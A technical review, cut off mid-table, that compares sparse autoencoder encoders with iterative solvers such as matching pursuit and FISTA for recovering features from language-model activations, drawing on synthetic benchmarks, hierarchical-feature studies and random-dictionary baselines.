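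The usual reply to the argument is that a network has many layers. This reply is stronger when it concerns the layers after the activation vector rather than those before it. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that several layers together can retrieve information that one layer cannot, and LISTA shows that a stack of layers can approximate a solver. O'Neill and colleagues appeal to the earlier layers. They call the restriction to simple encoders too strict because activations come from several rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, but a vector produced by a complicated computation can still be easy to read.

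How much of an iterative inference procedure a network could imitate depends on the network. GPT-2 Small, the language model that O'Neill and colleagues studied, has 12 layers, and only about three come after the point they examined. Each layer has 3,072 feed-forward neurons, too few to update all 16,896 coefficients of their dictionary at once. The remaining layers could still correct the coefficients of the few features they use, which would be closer to the single refinement step that worked best in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* than to hundreds of FISTA iterations.

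If later layers do untangle a feature in this way, it should be readable in a single step from those layers. An ordinary SAE trained on one of them should then find the feature, even though only a solver could find it at the earlier layer.

### Matching pursuit on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench provides the clearest evidence against a stronger encoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an average of 15 to 45 active atoms, using five random seeds at each level. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but poor dictionary MCC and F1.

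To find out why, they varied how much the true features overlap by storing the same 16,384 features in 256 to 1,536 dimensions. A feature's largest overlap averages 0.15 in the standard 768 dimensions. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so it would average about 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.26 in 256. More overlap should make the data harder to decompose, and explained variance did fall for the designs other than matching pursuit. For matching pursuit, explained variance rose, while dictionary MCC and F1 fell.

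A calculation with random vectors shows how overlap can help a greedy solver reduce the error without finding features. Suppose the residual is pure noise and the dictionary has 4,096 random atoms, none of which corresponds to anything in the data. In 1,536 dimensions, the atom closest to the residual has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, so using that atom removes a little under 1% of the remaining squared error. In 256 dimensions, the closest atom has a similarity of about 0.23 and removes about 5%. Matching pursuit can reduce the error this way at every step, choosing each atom to fit what the previous ones left over. A one-pass encoder chooses all its atoms from the original vector, so it cannot choose one to correct the errors left by others.

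Training can then damage the dictionary too. If the solver repeatedly uses an atom to reduce the remaining reconstruction error, the atom drifts towards whatever mixture best reduces that error.

This failure differs from the one in Anthropic's argument, where inference finds real features that are too well hidden for a network to use. Matching pursuit did badly because it reported features that were absent, even though linear probes could read the common features almost perfectly. Anthropic's team found a similar problem in their own work, where standard dictionary-learning methods had "significant issues with overfitting".

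BeFOND, an iterative method that can revise its early choices, beat the one-pass SAEs on the same benchmark when it had one atom per true feature, so the failure doesn't extend to every iterative method. In both results, though, the dictionary was retrained together with the solver. Running matching pursuit on the true directions would show how much of its low F1 comes from the solver and how much from the dictionary it learned.

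### Hierarchical features

Matching pursuit did much better in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a study of hierarchical features. The paper builds on earlier findings that language models tend to represent a general concept and its more specific versions in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. It calls this arrangement conditional orthogonality.

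Matching pursuit is well suited to features whose directions are perpendicular. Suppose an activation vector contains "dog" and, more weakly, "golden retriever", and the two directions are perpendicular. Choosing the "dog" atom removes everything in the "dog" direction from the residual but leaves the "golden retriever" part intact for the next step.

The researchers tested this on 20 artificial concepts: 11 general ones, three of which had three specific versions each. When concepts at the same level overlapped little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned atoms for the specific concepts that pointed partly towards the general one. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels, but its directions for specific concepts with the same parent pointed partly away from each other. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the relations within each level. As overlap within a level grew,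 its results also got worse, and eventually it preserved the hierarchy but captured the relations within each level less accurately.

SynthSAEBench also contains hierarchies, yet matching pursuit did poorly there, even in a version with trees up to six levels deep. This is probably because the benchmark's general and specific features are not specially arranged to be perpendicular. The benchmark also has far more features per dimension than the small test, and its SAEs have only one atom for every four features.

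Real language models could resemble either case. Chanin's *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025) compares matching-pursuit SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, all with about 32,000 atoms and 300 million training tokens. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction at both sparsity levels (about 85 and 265 active atoms), but it was clearly worse at sparse probing with one feature and with 16. Its absorption was also much worse than in the other SAEs, although the hierarchical design should have reduced it.

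Better reconstruction and more absorption can have the same cause. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an atom that points along the sum of the "golden retriever" and "dog" directions can represent both with one coefficient. This frees a place in the code for another atom and lowers the reconstruction error, but it leaves the "dog" atom inactive on golden retrievers. Chanin suggests that a more expressive encoder exploits this shortcut better. He describes the comparison as informal, and like the others it involved retraining the dictionary.

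*From Flat to Hierarchical* also reports that matching pursuit explained more variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity on all four vision models studied, including the image-text model CLIP. The paper treats this as indirect evidence of features that a linear encoder cannot detect. SynthSAEBench weakens that inference, because matching pursuit had the same advantage there on data whose features were all linear.

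The researchers also trained SAEs on CLIP's representations of images and their captions. Most atoms in ordinary SAEs responded to only images or only text, but with matching pursuit, many responded to both. The researchers suggest that the first few atoms account for what is specific to images or text, which leaves shared concepts in the residual for later atoms. Atoms for these concepts could be what someone studying CLIP wants to find. But an atom that the solver uses for miscellaneous leftovers would also be active on both images and text, so the balance of its activity doesn't show which kind of atom it is. Changing the atoms' coefficients and measuring the effect on how CLIP matches images to captions would be more informative.

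The researchers say they built their SAE to test what a different assumption about the features would reveal. They do not present it as a generally better design, and they say it may suit flat or tangled sets of features poorly.

### Are the features harder to interpret?

If stronger encoders mainly found artefacts, their features should be harder to describe. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with an ordinary SAE, an MLP encoder with one hidden layer, and sparse coding with 100 optimisation steps per batch. Each method trained its own dictionary of 16,896 atoms on 406 million tokens.

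They then picked 500 features per method at random and scored them by automated interpretation, with GPT-4o as both describer and judge. GPT-4o wrote each description using the tokens that most activated the feature and the words that the feature's atom made GPT-2 more or less likely to produce. The table reports the F1 of the judge's predictions, not the F1 from SynthSAEBench.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Active atoms per token | Dead atoms | Median F1 of descriptions |
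|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring coefficients below 0.00001 | None | About 0.6 |

The MLP had lower error than the SAE while using fewer active atoms, and its features were much easier to describe. This is good evidence against the idea that interpretable features require an encoder as simple as an SAE's. The paper's significance test is less convincing, because the reported Kruskal–Wallis statistic is 1,856 and the maximum possible with one score for each of 1,500 features is 1,499.

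The comparison provides little evidence about iterative solvers, because the MLP is also a one-pass encoder. The iterative method here is sparse coding, which O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised for an experiment of this size. They say poor training probably explains its lower score. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the MLP's advantage may also come from better atoms. A larger share of the MLP's atoms were dead, which could also have helped if those atoms would have been the hardest to describe.

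A feature can also be interpretable even if the network does not use it. The input to GPT-4o included the words each atom promoted, but the score depended only on predicting when the feature was active. The descriptions and tests also relied on strong activations, so they could not show whether weak ones were meaningful.

### Do solvers only adjust weak activations?

A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post about replacing the encoder guessed that gradient pursuit mostly relearns what the encoder does and gets its better reconstruction from uninterpretable adjustments to weak activations. To test this, the reader proposed setting all activations below about 3 to zero for both procedures and checking whether gradient pursuit's advantage disappears.

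A member of the team was confident that it would not, and pointed to the control in which gradient pursuit beat the encoder's atoms even when their coefficients were optimised. Gradient pursuit also assigns few small coefficients, so a threshold would remove little. The team member suggested that the encoder's weak activations might be less meaningful than those from gradient pursuit, because a one-pass encoder has trouble suppressing interference from other features.

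The control shows that the solver chooses different atoms and doesn't only adjust coefficients, but it doesn't show that those atoms are the right ones. The team had not blindly compared how interpretable the two sets of atoms were. According to the reply, gradient pursuit also has an artifact, which is that it nearly always adds atoms perpendicular to those it has already chosen. If two active features overlap strongly, the solver may therefore miss the second.

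*From Flat to Hierarchical* similarly found that its matching-pursuit dictionaries had more overlap overall than those of ordinary SAEs, but that the atoms active together on an input overlapped less. The paper presents this as a sign that the method separates concepts well. However, the way matching pursuit chooses atoms would tend to produce this result even if the network's own active features overlapped.

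The DeepMind team considered swapping a solver into a trained SAE much safer, with respect to Anthropic's concern, than learning a dictionary with a solver. The SAE had already learned the atoms, so a simple encoder could detect each of them on at least some inputs. But a solver can still activate an atom on an input where the network cannot detect it. The team member called the argument against solvers reasonable but had seen no experimental evidence for or against it.

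### A causal test of the extra activations

The activations to test are those that a solver produces and the encoder does not. An SAE's training doesn't account for how its atoms affect the rest of the network, so, as Anthropic points out, those effects can serve as an independent check.

The three atoms in a plane illustrate what such a check could detect. Suppose a later neuron reads feature 3 by computing w·x with w = (−1.33, 1), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Feature 3 alone turns the neuron on, feature 2 has no effect, and feature 1 lowers w·x. For x = (1.3, 0.4), matching pursuit assigns feature 3 a coefficient of 0.4, but w·x is about −1.33, so the neuron is off. Subtracting 0.4·a3 from x lowers w·x to −1.73, and the output is still zero. If feature 3 were active alone at 0.4, the neuron would output 0.4, and the same subtraction would turn it off.

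If features 1 and 3 really were active at 1.3 and 0.4, x would be the same and the solver's code would be correct, but the neuron still could not read feature 3. Anthropic worries about this situation, and comparing codes with the true activations would not reveal it. Adding more of the atom wouldn't reveal it either, because a large enough addition turns the neuron on whether or not it was reading the feature before.

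On a language model, researchers could keep one dictionary and run both procedures on the same inputs. Wherever only the solver activates a feature, they would subtract only z_j·a_j from the activation vector and run the remaining layers. They would then compare the effect with that of removing the same feature at a similar strength on inputs where both procedures activate it. This comparison needs a control because removing an atom also disturbs every feature that overlaps with it. To measure this disturbance, they would subtract an equal amount of an atom that neither procedure activated but that has a similar inner product with the input.

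If removing the solver's extra activations had the feature's usual effects, the network would be using them, and the case for simple encoders would fail for that dictionary. If the effects were no different from the control's, the concern that the network doesn't use these activations would be justified. Effects that appeared only several layers later would support the reply that multiple layers can work together to untangle features.

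Existing results are relevant but don't settle whether the network uses the features that stronger inference procedures find. Mendoza-Smith found that replacing the encoder with OMP raised loss recovered by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B for his most compressed dictionaries. The later layers therefore work better with the new reconstruction, as they would with almost any vector closer to the original, but this doesn't show that they use the individual atoms.

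Sun, Wang and Hu's work on Pythia-160M provides more direct evidence. According to Vafaii and colleagues, refining or replacing the encoder's codes made interventions more selective in a test with targeted probes, and generally improved intervention scores on text generated by the model. If the baseline was the same faulty Pythia encoder as in their reconstruction tests, almost any repair might have helped. The gains could also come from better coefficients for atoms the encoder had already found, since these tests do not isolate the solver's extra activations.

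## When is the dictionary the part that limits recovery?

On synthetic data, researchers know the true directions and codes, so they can check whether a solver chooses the right atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this in detail and concluded that the dictionary, not the encoder, keeps SAEs from recovering features. Their results support this for SAEs whose atoms are far from the true directions, but suggest that a better solver helps a lot when the atoms are nearly right.

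### New combinations of familiar features

Each activation vector in the study is a sum of up to k features, usually 10, with coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no noise. The feature directions are random, and the number of features, d, ranges from 50 to 10,000. The number of dimensions is roughly 2k·ln(d/k), a formula from compressed sensing. With k = 10, this gives 47 dimensions for 100 features and about 139 for 10,000.

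The training data leave out some combinations of features. Whenever feature 1 is active in training, the other active features come from the first half of the list. In the test data, feature 1 is always active and the other active features all come from the second half. The researchers measure code MCC and also train a simple classifier on the codes to predict whether feature 1's coefficient is above 0.5.

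An encoder could learn to treat features from the first half as evidence for feature 1, which works in training and fails in the test. A per-input solver uses only the activation vector and the dictionary, so if the dictionary is right, a new combination is no harder for it than a familiar one.

A small example with three features in two dimensions shows an encoder failing in this way. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units, and the SAE recovered the coefficients almost perfectly on the training pairs. It was completely wrong on the new pair because it explained every vector with a pair from training. An SAE that gets both the coefficients and the reconstruction right on the training pairs must have roughly the right atoms, so the error probably came from the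 encoder.

### What the true dictionary makes possible

The researchers use FISTA with the true dictionary as an upper bound, which they call the oracle. It stayed close to perfect at every size they tested, and the classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on new combinations. When they varied the number of dimensions, the oracle's code MCC jumped to nearly 1 about where the formula predicts. The SAEs also improved with more dimensions but levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

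The paper gives two different minimums for the oracle's code MCC, 0.95 in the results and 0.83 in the conclusion. The 0.95 accompanies results on familiar combinations and the 0.83 describes new ones, which probably explains the difference. The two averages also can't cover the same features, because almost half of the features never occur in the test data and a correlation with a coefficient that is always zero is undefined.

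Even at 0.83, the oracle shows that the activation vectors contain enough information to recover most of the code, but not that any method could learn the necessary dictionary from the data.

### Three codes from one dictionary

To find out which part was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze each SAE's dictionary and computed codes for the same activation vectors in three ways:

- with the SAE's own encoder;
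- with FISTA, starting from all zeros;
- with FISTA, starting from the encoder's code.

For comparison, they ran classical dictionary learning, which used FISTA for its codes and learned its own dictionary.

All three sets of codes were similarly poor, with a code MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4. Classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked.

The two FISTA runs were bound to agree, because the L1 problem is convex and 100 iterations were enough to solve it. Their agreement is a check that the solver converged. The codes were poor because the L1 solution was poor for that dictionary and penalty.

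FISTA's penalty of λ = 0.1 was 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs and could have been wrong, so the researchers also tried values from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features, the best value was about 0.5. It raised code MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, while the oracle reached about 0.95. Replacing the encoder with FISTA therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. In an appendix, the researchers also report that FISTA consistently improved on the SAEs' own codes, especially for new combinations. The paper's conclusion that replacing the encoder "does not help" is too strong, although most of the gap remained.

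TopK is a bigger exception. With 100 features, the TopK SAE learned good atoms, with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true directions. According to the paper, its decoder reaches a code MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations "on its own". That score appears to come from FISTA rather than the SAE's encoder, because it is also the starting point when the researchers continue classical dictionary learning from the TopK dictionary. In a separate experiment with 100 features, the TopK encoder's own codes levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45.

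If that reading is right, replacing the encoder with a solver roughly doubled code MCC. The comparison is rough because the encoder was scored on familiar combinations, but new ones are unlikely to be easier for it. In this case the encoder was limiting recovery, and the dictionary was good enough for the solver to do well.

This may also be why two abstracts of the same paper contradict each other. The one in the ICML 2026 listing identifies the dictionary as the problem. The one in the UAI 2026 proceedings identifies the encoder, and states that per-input inference "substantially improves" performance on new combinations even with a dictionary learned by an SAE. Both can be true of different SAEs in the study, or of different measures, since replacing the encoder with per-input inference can improve the codes substantially and still leave them far worse than the oracle's.

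### Two failures with the same code MCC

Code MCC alone can't identify the faulty part. Take two true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose coefficients z1 and z2 vary independently and by the same amount. Suppose an SAE has exactly the right atoms, but its encoder mixes the features and returns

0.8·z1 + 0.6·z2 and −0.6·z1 + 0.8·z2.

Suppose another SAE has rotated atoms, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and an encoder that is perfect for those atoms. The encoder takes the inner product of each atom with the activation vector (z1, z2), which gives exactly the same two numbers.

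| | Right atoms, mixing encoder | Rotated atoms, perfect encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Code MCC | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dictionary MCC | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Unexplained variance | 40% | 0% |
| Code MCC after a swap to an exact solver | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The two SAEs have identical codes, so no measure that uses only codes can distinguish them. Dictionary MCC and a swap both can. Explained variance also differs, but it is higher for the SAE with the wrong atoms.

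Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore measure in turn whether the atoms point in the right directions, whether the code uses the right atoms, and whether the coefficients follow the true ones. They attribute failure to the dictionary whenever the atoms are bad, regardless of what the encoder does, and to the encoder when the atoms are good but code MCC is low.

They also treat support precision and recall as measures of the encoder alone, but the example shows that these scores can also depend on the dictionary. When only feature 1 is active, both SAEs activate both atoms. The SAE with the right atoms does so because of its encoder, but the one with rotated atoms needs both to reconstruct the vector. A wrong support is evidence against the encoder only if a solver finds a better support with the same dictionary.

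### What the diagnosis found

The average cosine between atoms and true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the type of SAE. The atoms had about the right lengths, and correcting the lengths did not improve the codes, so the error was in the atoms' directions.

The supports were also bad. The table compares a small and a large version of the data, both with 10 active features. The paper does not specify which size its 90% figure refers to, but the figure can only fit the smaller sizes, because the same SAEs activated 2% to 6% of their atoms at 5,000 features.

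| | 100 features | 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU: atoms active | About 90% | About 120 |
| ReLU: precision | About 0.1 | 0.009 |
| JumpReLU: atoms active | About 90% | About 300 |
| JumpReLU: precision | About 0.1 | 0.005 |
| TopK: atoms active | 10 | About 10 |
| TopK: precision | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Precision of atoms chosen at random | 0.1 | 0.002 |

With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were no more precise than random choice. With 5,000, they did better than chance but found only one or two of the 10 active features on a typical input. The paper is inconsistent about TopK. According to two captions in the appendix, its average cosine stays above 0.9 and its precision near 0.5 at every size, but according to the main text, both collapse at 5,000 features.

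An SAE that activates 90 of its 100 atoms is hardly sparse. Dictionary learning depends on sparsity, because without it many dictionaries can rebuild the same data. In 47 dimensions, any 47 linearly independent atoms can rebuild every vector, so reconstruction does little to push an SAE that can use 90 toward the true directions. The training penalty of 0.0001 was probably too weak. The researchers varied only the FISTA penalty, after the dictionary was fixed, so their test doesn't rule this out.

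TopK supports this explanation. It has the same kind of one-pass encoder as the other SAEs but allows only 10 active atoms, and with 100 features it learned good directions. A one-pass encoder therefore doesn't by itself prevent an SAE from learning a good dictionary.

Earlier experiments with toy data support the same conclusion. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith reports that SAEs usually recovered the features of a small artificial network perfectly, and that their behaviour changed sharply as he varied their width and sparsity penalty. Recovery became harder when there were many more features than dimensions. The network had learned how to arrange its feature directions, which may have made them easier to recover than random ones.

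### More data and more features

With 100 features, classical dictionary learning's code MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training vectors to about 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs barely improved, even with 100,000 vectors, and the JumpReLU SAE's code MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that longer training led this SAE to a poor local solution.

Classical dictionary learning then failed as the number of features grew, and its code MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. With 5,000, the average cosine was only about 0.25, and the SAEs did about as badly. If the formula also set the number of dimensions here, there were about 125. Among 5,000 random atoms in 125 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.33 with it, so neither method had clearly learned anything about the true directions.

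The researchers conclude that dictionary learning is the main obstacle at scale. But they kept the number of training vectors at 5,000 while increasing the number of features, so each feature appeared less often.

| Features | Training vectors | Average appearances per feature | Code MCC of classical dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | About 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | About 0.98 |
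| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | About 0.3 |

No method could learn 10,000 directions reliably from five examples of each when every example also contains nine other features. The failure at 10,000 features may therefore be due to too little data rather than the size of the dictionary. The experiment that varied the amount of data had only 100 features, so it can't separate these explanations.

SAEs for language models are trained on far more data. When Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 300 million tokens, about 32,000 atoms and 85 active atoms per token, each atom was active about 800,000 times on average. Some features are much rarer, but few could be as rare as those in the largest synthetic test.

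Computation time is a more general obstacle. Classical dictionary learning took about as long as SAE training for dictionaries of up to 1,000 features, but as long as 6,000 seconds for the largest ones. Starting from an SAE's dictionary can save some of this time. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary started at a code MCC of 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds of updates, while a random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to catch up. The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries also saved 20 to 50 rounds, so they contained some useful structure even though their codes were poor. All starting points led to the same final score. The time saved by starting from an SAE's dictionary disappeared at 5,000 features or more.

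### Results on real language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared classical dictionary learning with SAEs on two language models, using the probing test from SAEBench. For Pythia-70M, both methods learned 2,048 atoms from only 50,000 tokens. The evaluation used eight text-classification data sets, each with 1,000 test examples.

| Codes or activations given to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
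|---|---|---|
| Classical dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | – | 95.62% |

The difference on Pythia is 0.17 percentage points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.3 points expected for each score with 8,000 test examples. On Gemma, classical dictionary learning beat the SAE by 1.16 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, but it beat the raw activations by only 0.17 points.

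Like joint retraining, this comparison changes both parts at once, so it can't show whether the gain on Gemma came from better atoms, better codes or both. Running FISTA on the SAE's dictionary would help separate the two effects, as it did on the synthetic data.

Probing is also a weak test of whether the codes are right, because a representation can do well on one label while getting nearly all the other features wrong. On the synthetic data with 10,000 features, the researchers trained a linear readout to predict every coefficient directly from the activation vector. Its code MCC was only 0.07. But given one random vector where feature 1's coefficient was above 0.5 and another where it was below 0.5, the readout's output for feature 1 was higher on the first about 93% of the time.

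### Why the swaps disagree

The swaps on language models mostly produced clear gains, whereas the main synthetic result here was a small gain or none. The experiments differ in dictionary quality, solver and what they measured.

| Experiment | Dictionary | Solver | Measure | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, language models | Learned, accuracy unknown | Gradient pursuit | Loss recovered | Clear gain |
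| Sun and colleagues, language models | Learned, accuracy unknown | ISTA | Error and defects | Mostly gains |
| O'Neill and colleagues, synthetic | True | L1 solver | Code MCC | Gain |
| O'Neill and colleagues, synthetic | Learned | L1 solver | Code MCC | Almost none |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, ReLU and JumpReLU | Learned, mostly wrong | FISTA | Code MCC | Small or none |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, TopK, 100 features | Learned, nearly right | FISTA | Code MCC | Apparently large |

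The choice of measure could produce the disagreement even within a single experiment. If the encoder of the SAE with rotated atoms from the earlier example also halved every coefficient, the reconstruction would be half of x, leaving a quarter of the variance unexplained. Replacing the encoder with an exact solver would remove that error. Code MCC would stay at 0.8, because the atoms would still be rotated and correlation ignores scale. Whether someone reported a large gain or none would therefore depend on whether they measured reconstruction or code MCC.

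The solvers also had different constraints. Google DeepMind compared gradient pursuit with the encoder at equal L0, so the solver gained by not using atoms for tiny coefficients. FISTA with a fixed penalty doesn't match the encoder's L0, and code MCC doesn't measure how many atoms are active. A solver could therefore replace a code that uses 90 atoms with one that uses 10 and raise its MCC only slightly.

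On the synthetic data, how much solvers helped depended mostly on the accuracy of the dictionary. They helped when the atoms were right or nearly right, and did little when the atoms were far off. O'Neill and colleagues also found that sparse coding, which learns its own dictionary, had its largest advantage over SAEs where compressed sensing theory predicts that the true codes are recoverable.

But a small gain from a swap doesn't show that the encoder is good. For the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with 5,000 features, the study measured code MCC for three of the four possible combinations:

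| | One-pass encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's dictionary | About 0.25 | About 0.4 at best |
| True dictionary | Not tested | About 0.95 |

The missing test would train a one-pass encoder for the true dictionary. If it scored 0.9, the learned dictionary would be almost the whole problem. If it scored 0.4, both the dictionary and the encoder would limit recovery, and fixing either one alone would achieve little. O'Neill and colleagues ran this test with 16 features, and the encoder did worse than the solver, but nobody has reported it at this size. Adding this test should be fairly easy, because the code that Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) released as *Compositional Sparse OOD* already has separate scripts for the other controlled experiments.

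Researchers can't fill in the bottom row for a language model, because nobody has the true dictionary. Google DeepMind's random dictionary reconstructed activations very poorly, so its SAEs had at least learned something that random atoms lack. This result doesn't show whether the SAEs' atoms are accurate enough for a solver to recover the right features, as in the TopK case, or only accurate enough to lower reconstruction error.

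## How well do random or merely sampled dictionaries score?

Researchers don't know a language model's true dictionary, but they can still compare a learned dictionary with an untrained one. If random directions, or activation vectors sampled from the data, score about as well as learned atoms, then either learning added little or the score barely depends on the atoms.

### An early grid from image recognition

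In 2011, sparse coding was beating simpler methods at classifying images, but it was unclear whether its dictionaries or its codes explained the advantage. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) combined nine ways of filling a dictionary with several encoders. Their largest test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each input vector was a patch of 6 by 6 pixels (108 numbers), and each dictionary had 1,600 atoms. A linear classifier predicted the class from the average code in each quarter of the image.

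The soft threshold is a one-pass ReLU encoder that uses the atoms as its weights and the same offset for every atom. The "usual" encoder in the table is the one normally paired with each training method. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly in cross-validation.

| Dictionary | Usual encoder | Sparse coding | OMP, 1 atom | OMP, 10 atoms | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
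| Random noise | 70.5 | 74.0 | 65.8 | 68.6 | 73.2 |
| Random patches from the data | 76.0 | 76.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 78.1 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 74.1 | 76.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 76.7 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| OMP, 1 atom | 71.4 | 78.7 | 71.4 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| OMP, 2 atoms | 73.8 | 78.5 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
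| OMP, 5 atoms | 75.4 | 78.8 | 71.0 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| OMP, 10 atoms | 75.3 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.4 |

With the usual encoders, sparse coding beat one-atom OMP, a close relative of k-means clustering, by 77.9% to 71.4%. When both dictionaries used sparse coding as the encoder, they scored about the same (78.5% against 78.7%). Dictionaries of random patches with the soft threshold reached 79.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set, slightly above the 78.8% for a system that used sparse coding for both the dictionary and the encoder. On NORB, a set of cluttered photographs of toys, random patches with sparse coding as the encoder reached 95.0%, above the best published result at the time, 94.4%.

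Coates and Ng concluded that the encoder matters more than the dictionary. The grid supports this if the comparison includes the weak encoders. Moving from one-atom OMP to the soft threshold added 7.5 to 8.8 points for every dictionary except noise, whereas the choice among those dictionaries changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points with the two best encoders, sparse coding and the soft threshold. But these two encoders never differed by more than 1.6 points, so someone choosing between them had slightly more to gain from a better dictionary. With the soft threshold, noise scored 4.9 points below random patches, so the atoms had to resemble the data even though they didn't have to be learned.

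Their explanation is that atoms only need to cover the region where the data lie, so that a few are close to any input. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries. The encoder also mattered more when labels were scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 training images per class, randomly sampled atoms matched learned ones at 72.6% accuracy when sparse coding assigned the activations, but fell to 64.3% with the soft threshold.

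This evidence comes from earlier work on image recognition, where the goal was accuracy rather than finding true features. The classifier could weight 12,800 numbers per image in whatever way predicted the class, so no single number had to correspond to anything. It didn't use a reconstruction either, so the atoms affected accuracy only through the codes they produced.

### Explained variance without the true features

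Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and the SAEs had 3,200 atoms and an L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 6% down to three in a million.

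| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

The BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance with equal frequencies and 71% with unequal ones. Korznikov and colleagues treat these as good reconstructions and conclude that reconstruction quality is weak evidence of whether the atoms are right.

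It helps to know what random atoms would achieve. Suppose an encoder picks the 20 of 3,200 random atoms that have the largest inner products with x, and uses those inner products as coefficients after shrinking them all by the same factor. Let s be the sum of the squared cosines between x and the chosen atoms. With the best shrinkage factor, the reconstruction explains a share of roughly

s / (1 + s)

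because the parts of the atoms that point towards x add up, while the other parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. In 100 dimensions s is about 1.5, which gives about 60%. Refitting the coefficients by least squares brings it to nearly 70%. So an explained variance of 0.67 is about what a dictionary of this size would reach without any training, and it is no surprise that SAEs at that level had recovered almost nothing.

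With unequal frequencies, the 9% figure understates how much of the data's activity the recovered features account for. Those features were almost all among the most common, and in the distribution that generated the data, the most common 9% account for about 59% of all activations. TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. A researcher looking for rare features would still want the plain count, since the SAEs missed nearly all of those.

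The TopK result is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that minimising reconstruction error leads SAEs to any sparse code that works. TopK minimises the same error and found nearly every feature when frequencies were equal. It differs from BatchTopK only in applying the limit of 20 atoms to each input instead of across the batch. This small change raised recovery from three features to almost all 3,200, which suggests that the other SAEs got stuck in training, not that the objective cannot identify the features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that TopK learned good directions where ReLU and JumpReLU did not.

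Korznikov and colleagues scored only the atoms. Even a solver given the true dictionary might have failed to recover the codes, because the data had only half the dimensions required by the formula that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used, 2k·ln(d/k). With k = 20 active features out of d = 3,200, that formula gives about 200 dimensions.

They repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, which has enough dimensions by the same formula, and TopK again did best. With an L0 of 100, the average cosine between true features and their closest atoms was 0.83 for TopK, about 0.49 for BatchTopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs, the worst here, to be the best on dictionary MCC. The two measures are not identical, but the reversal suggests that training settings matter at least as much as the type of SAE.

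### Freezing parts of an SAE at random

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part fixed at, or close to, its random starting point:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the atoms stay random, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each atom can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts its thresholds and the atoms.

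They trained each version on activations from 500 million tokens, taken at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 32 atoms per dimension (73,728 for Gemma). They tried drawing the random vectors both uniformly over all directions and from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations, which makes more of the vectors point where the activations vary most. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160.

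| Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
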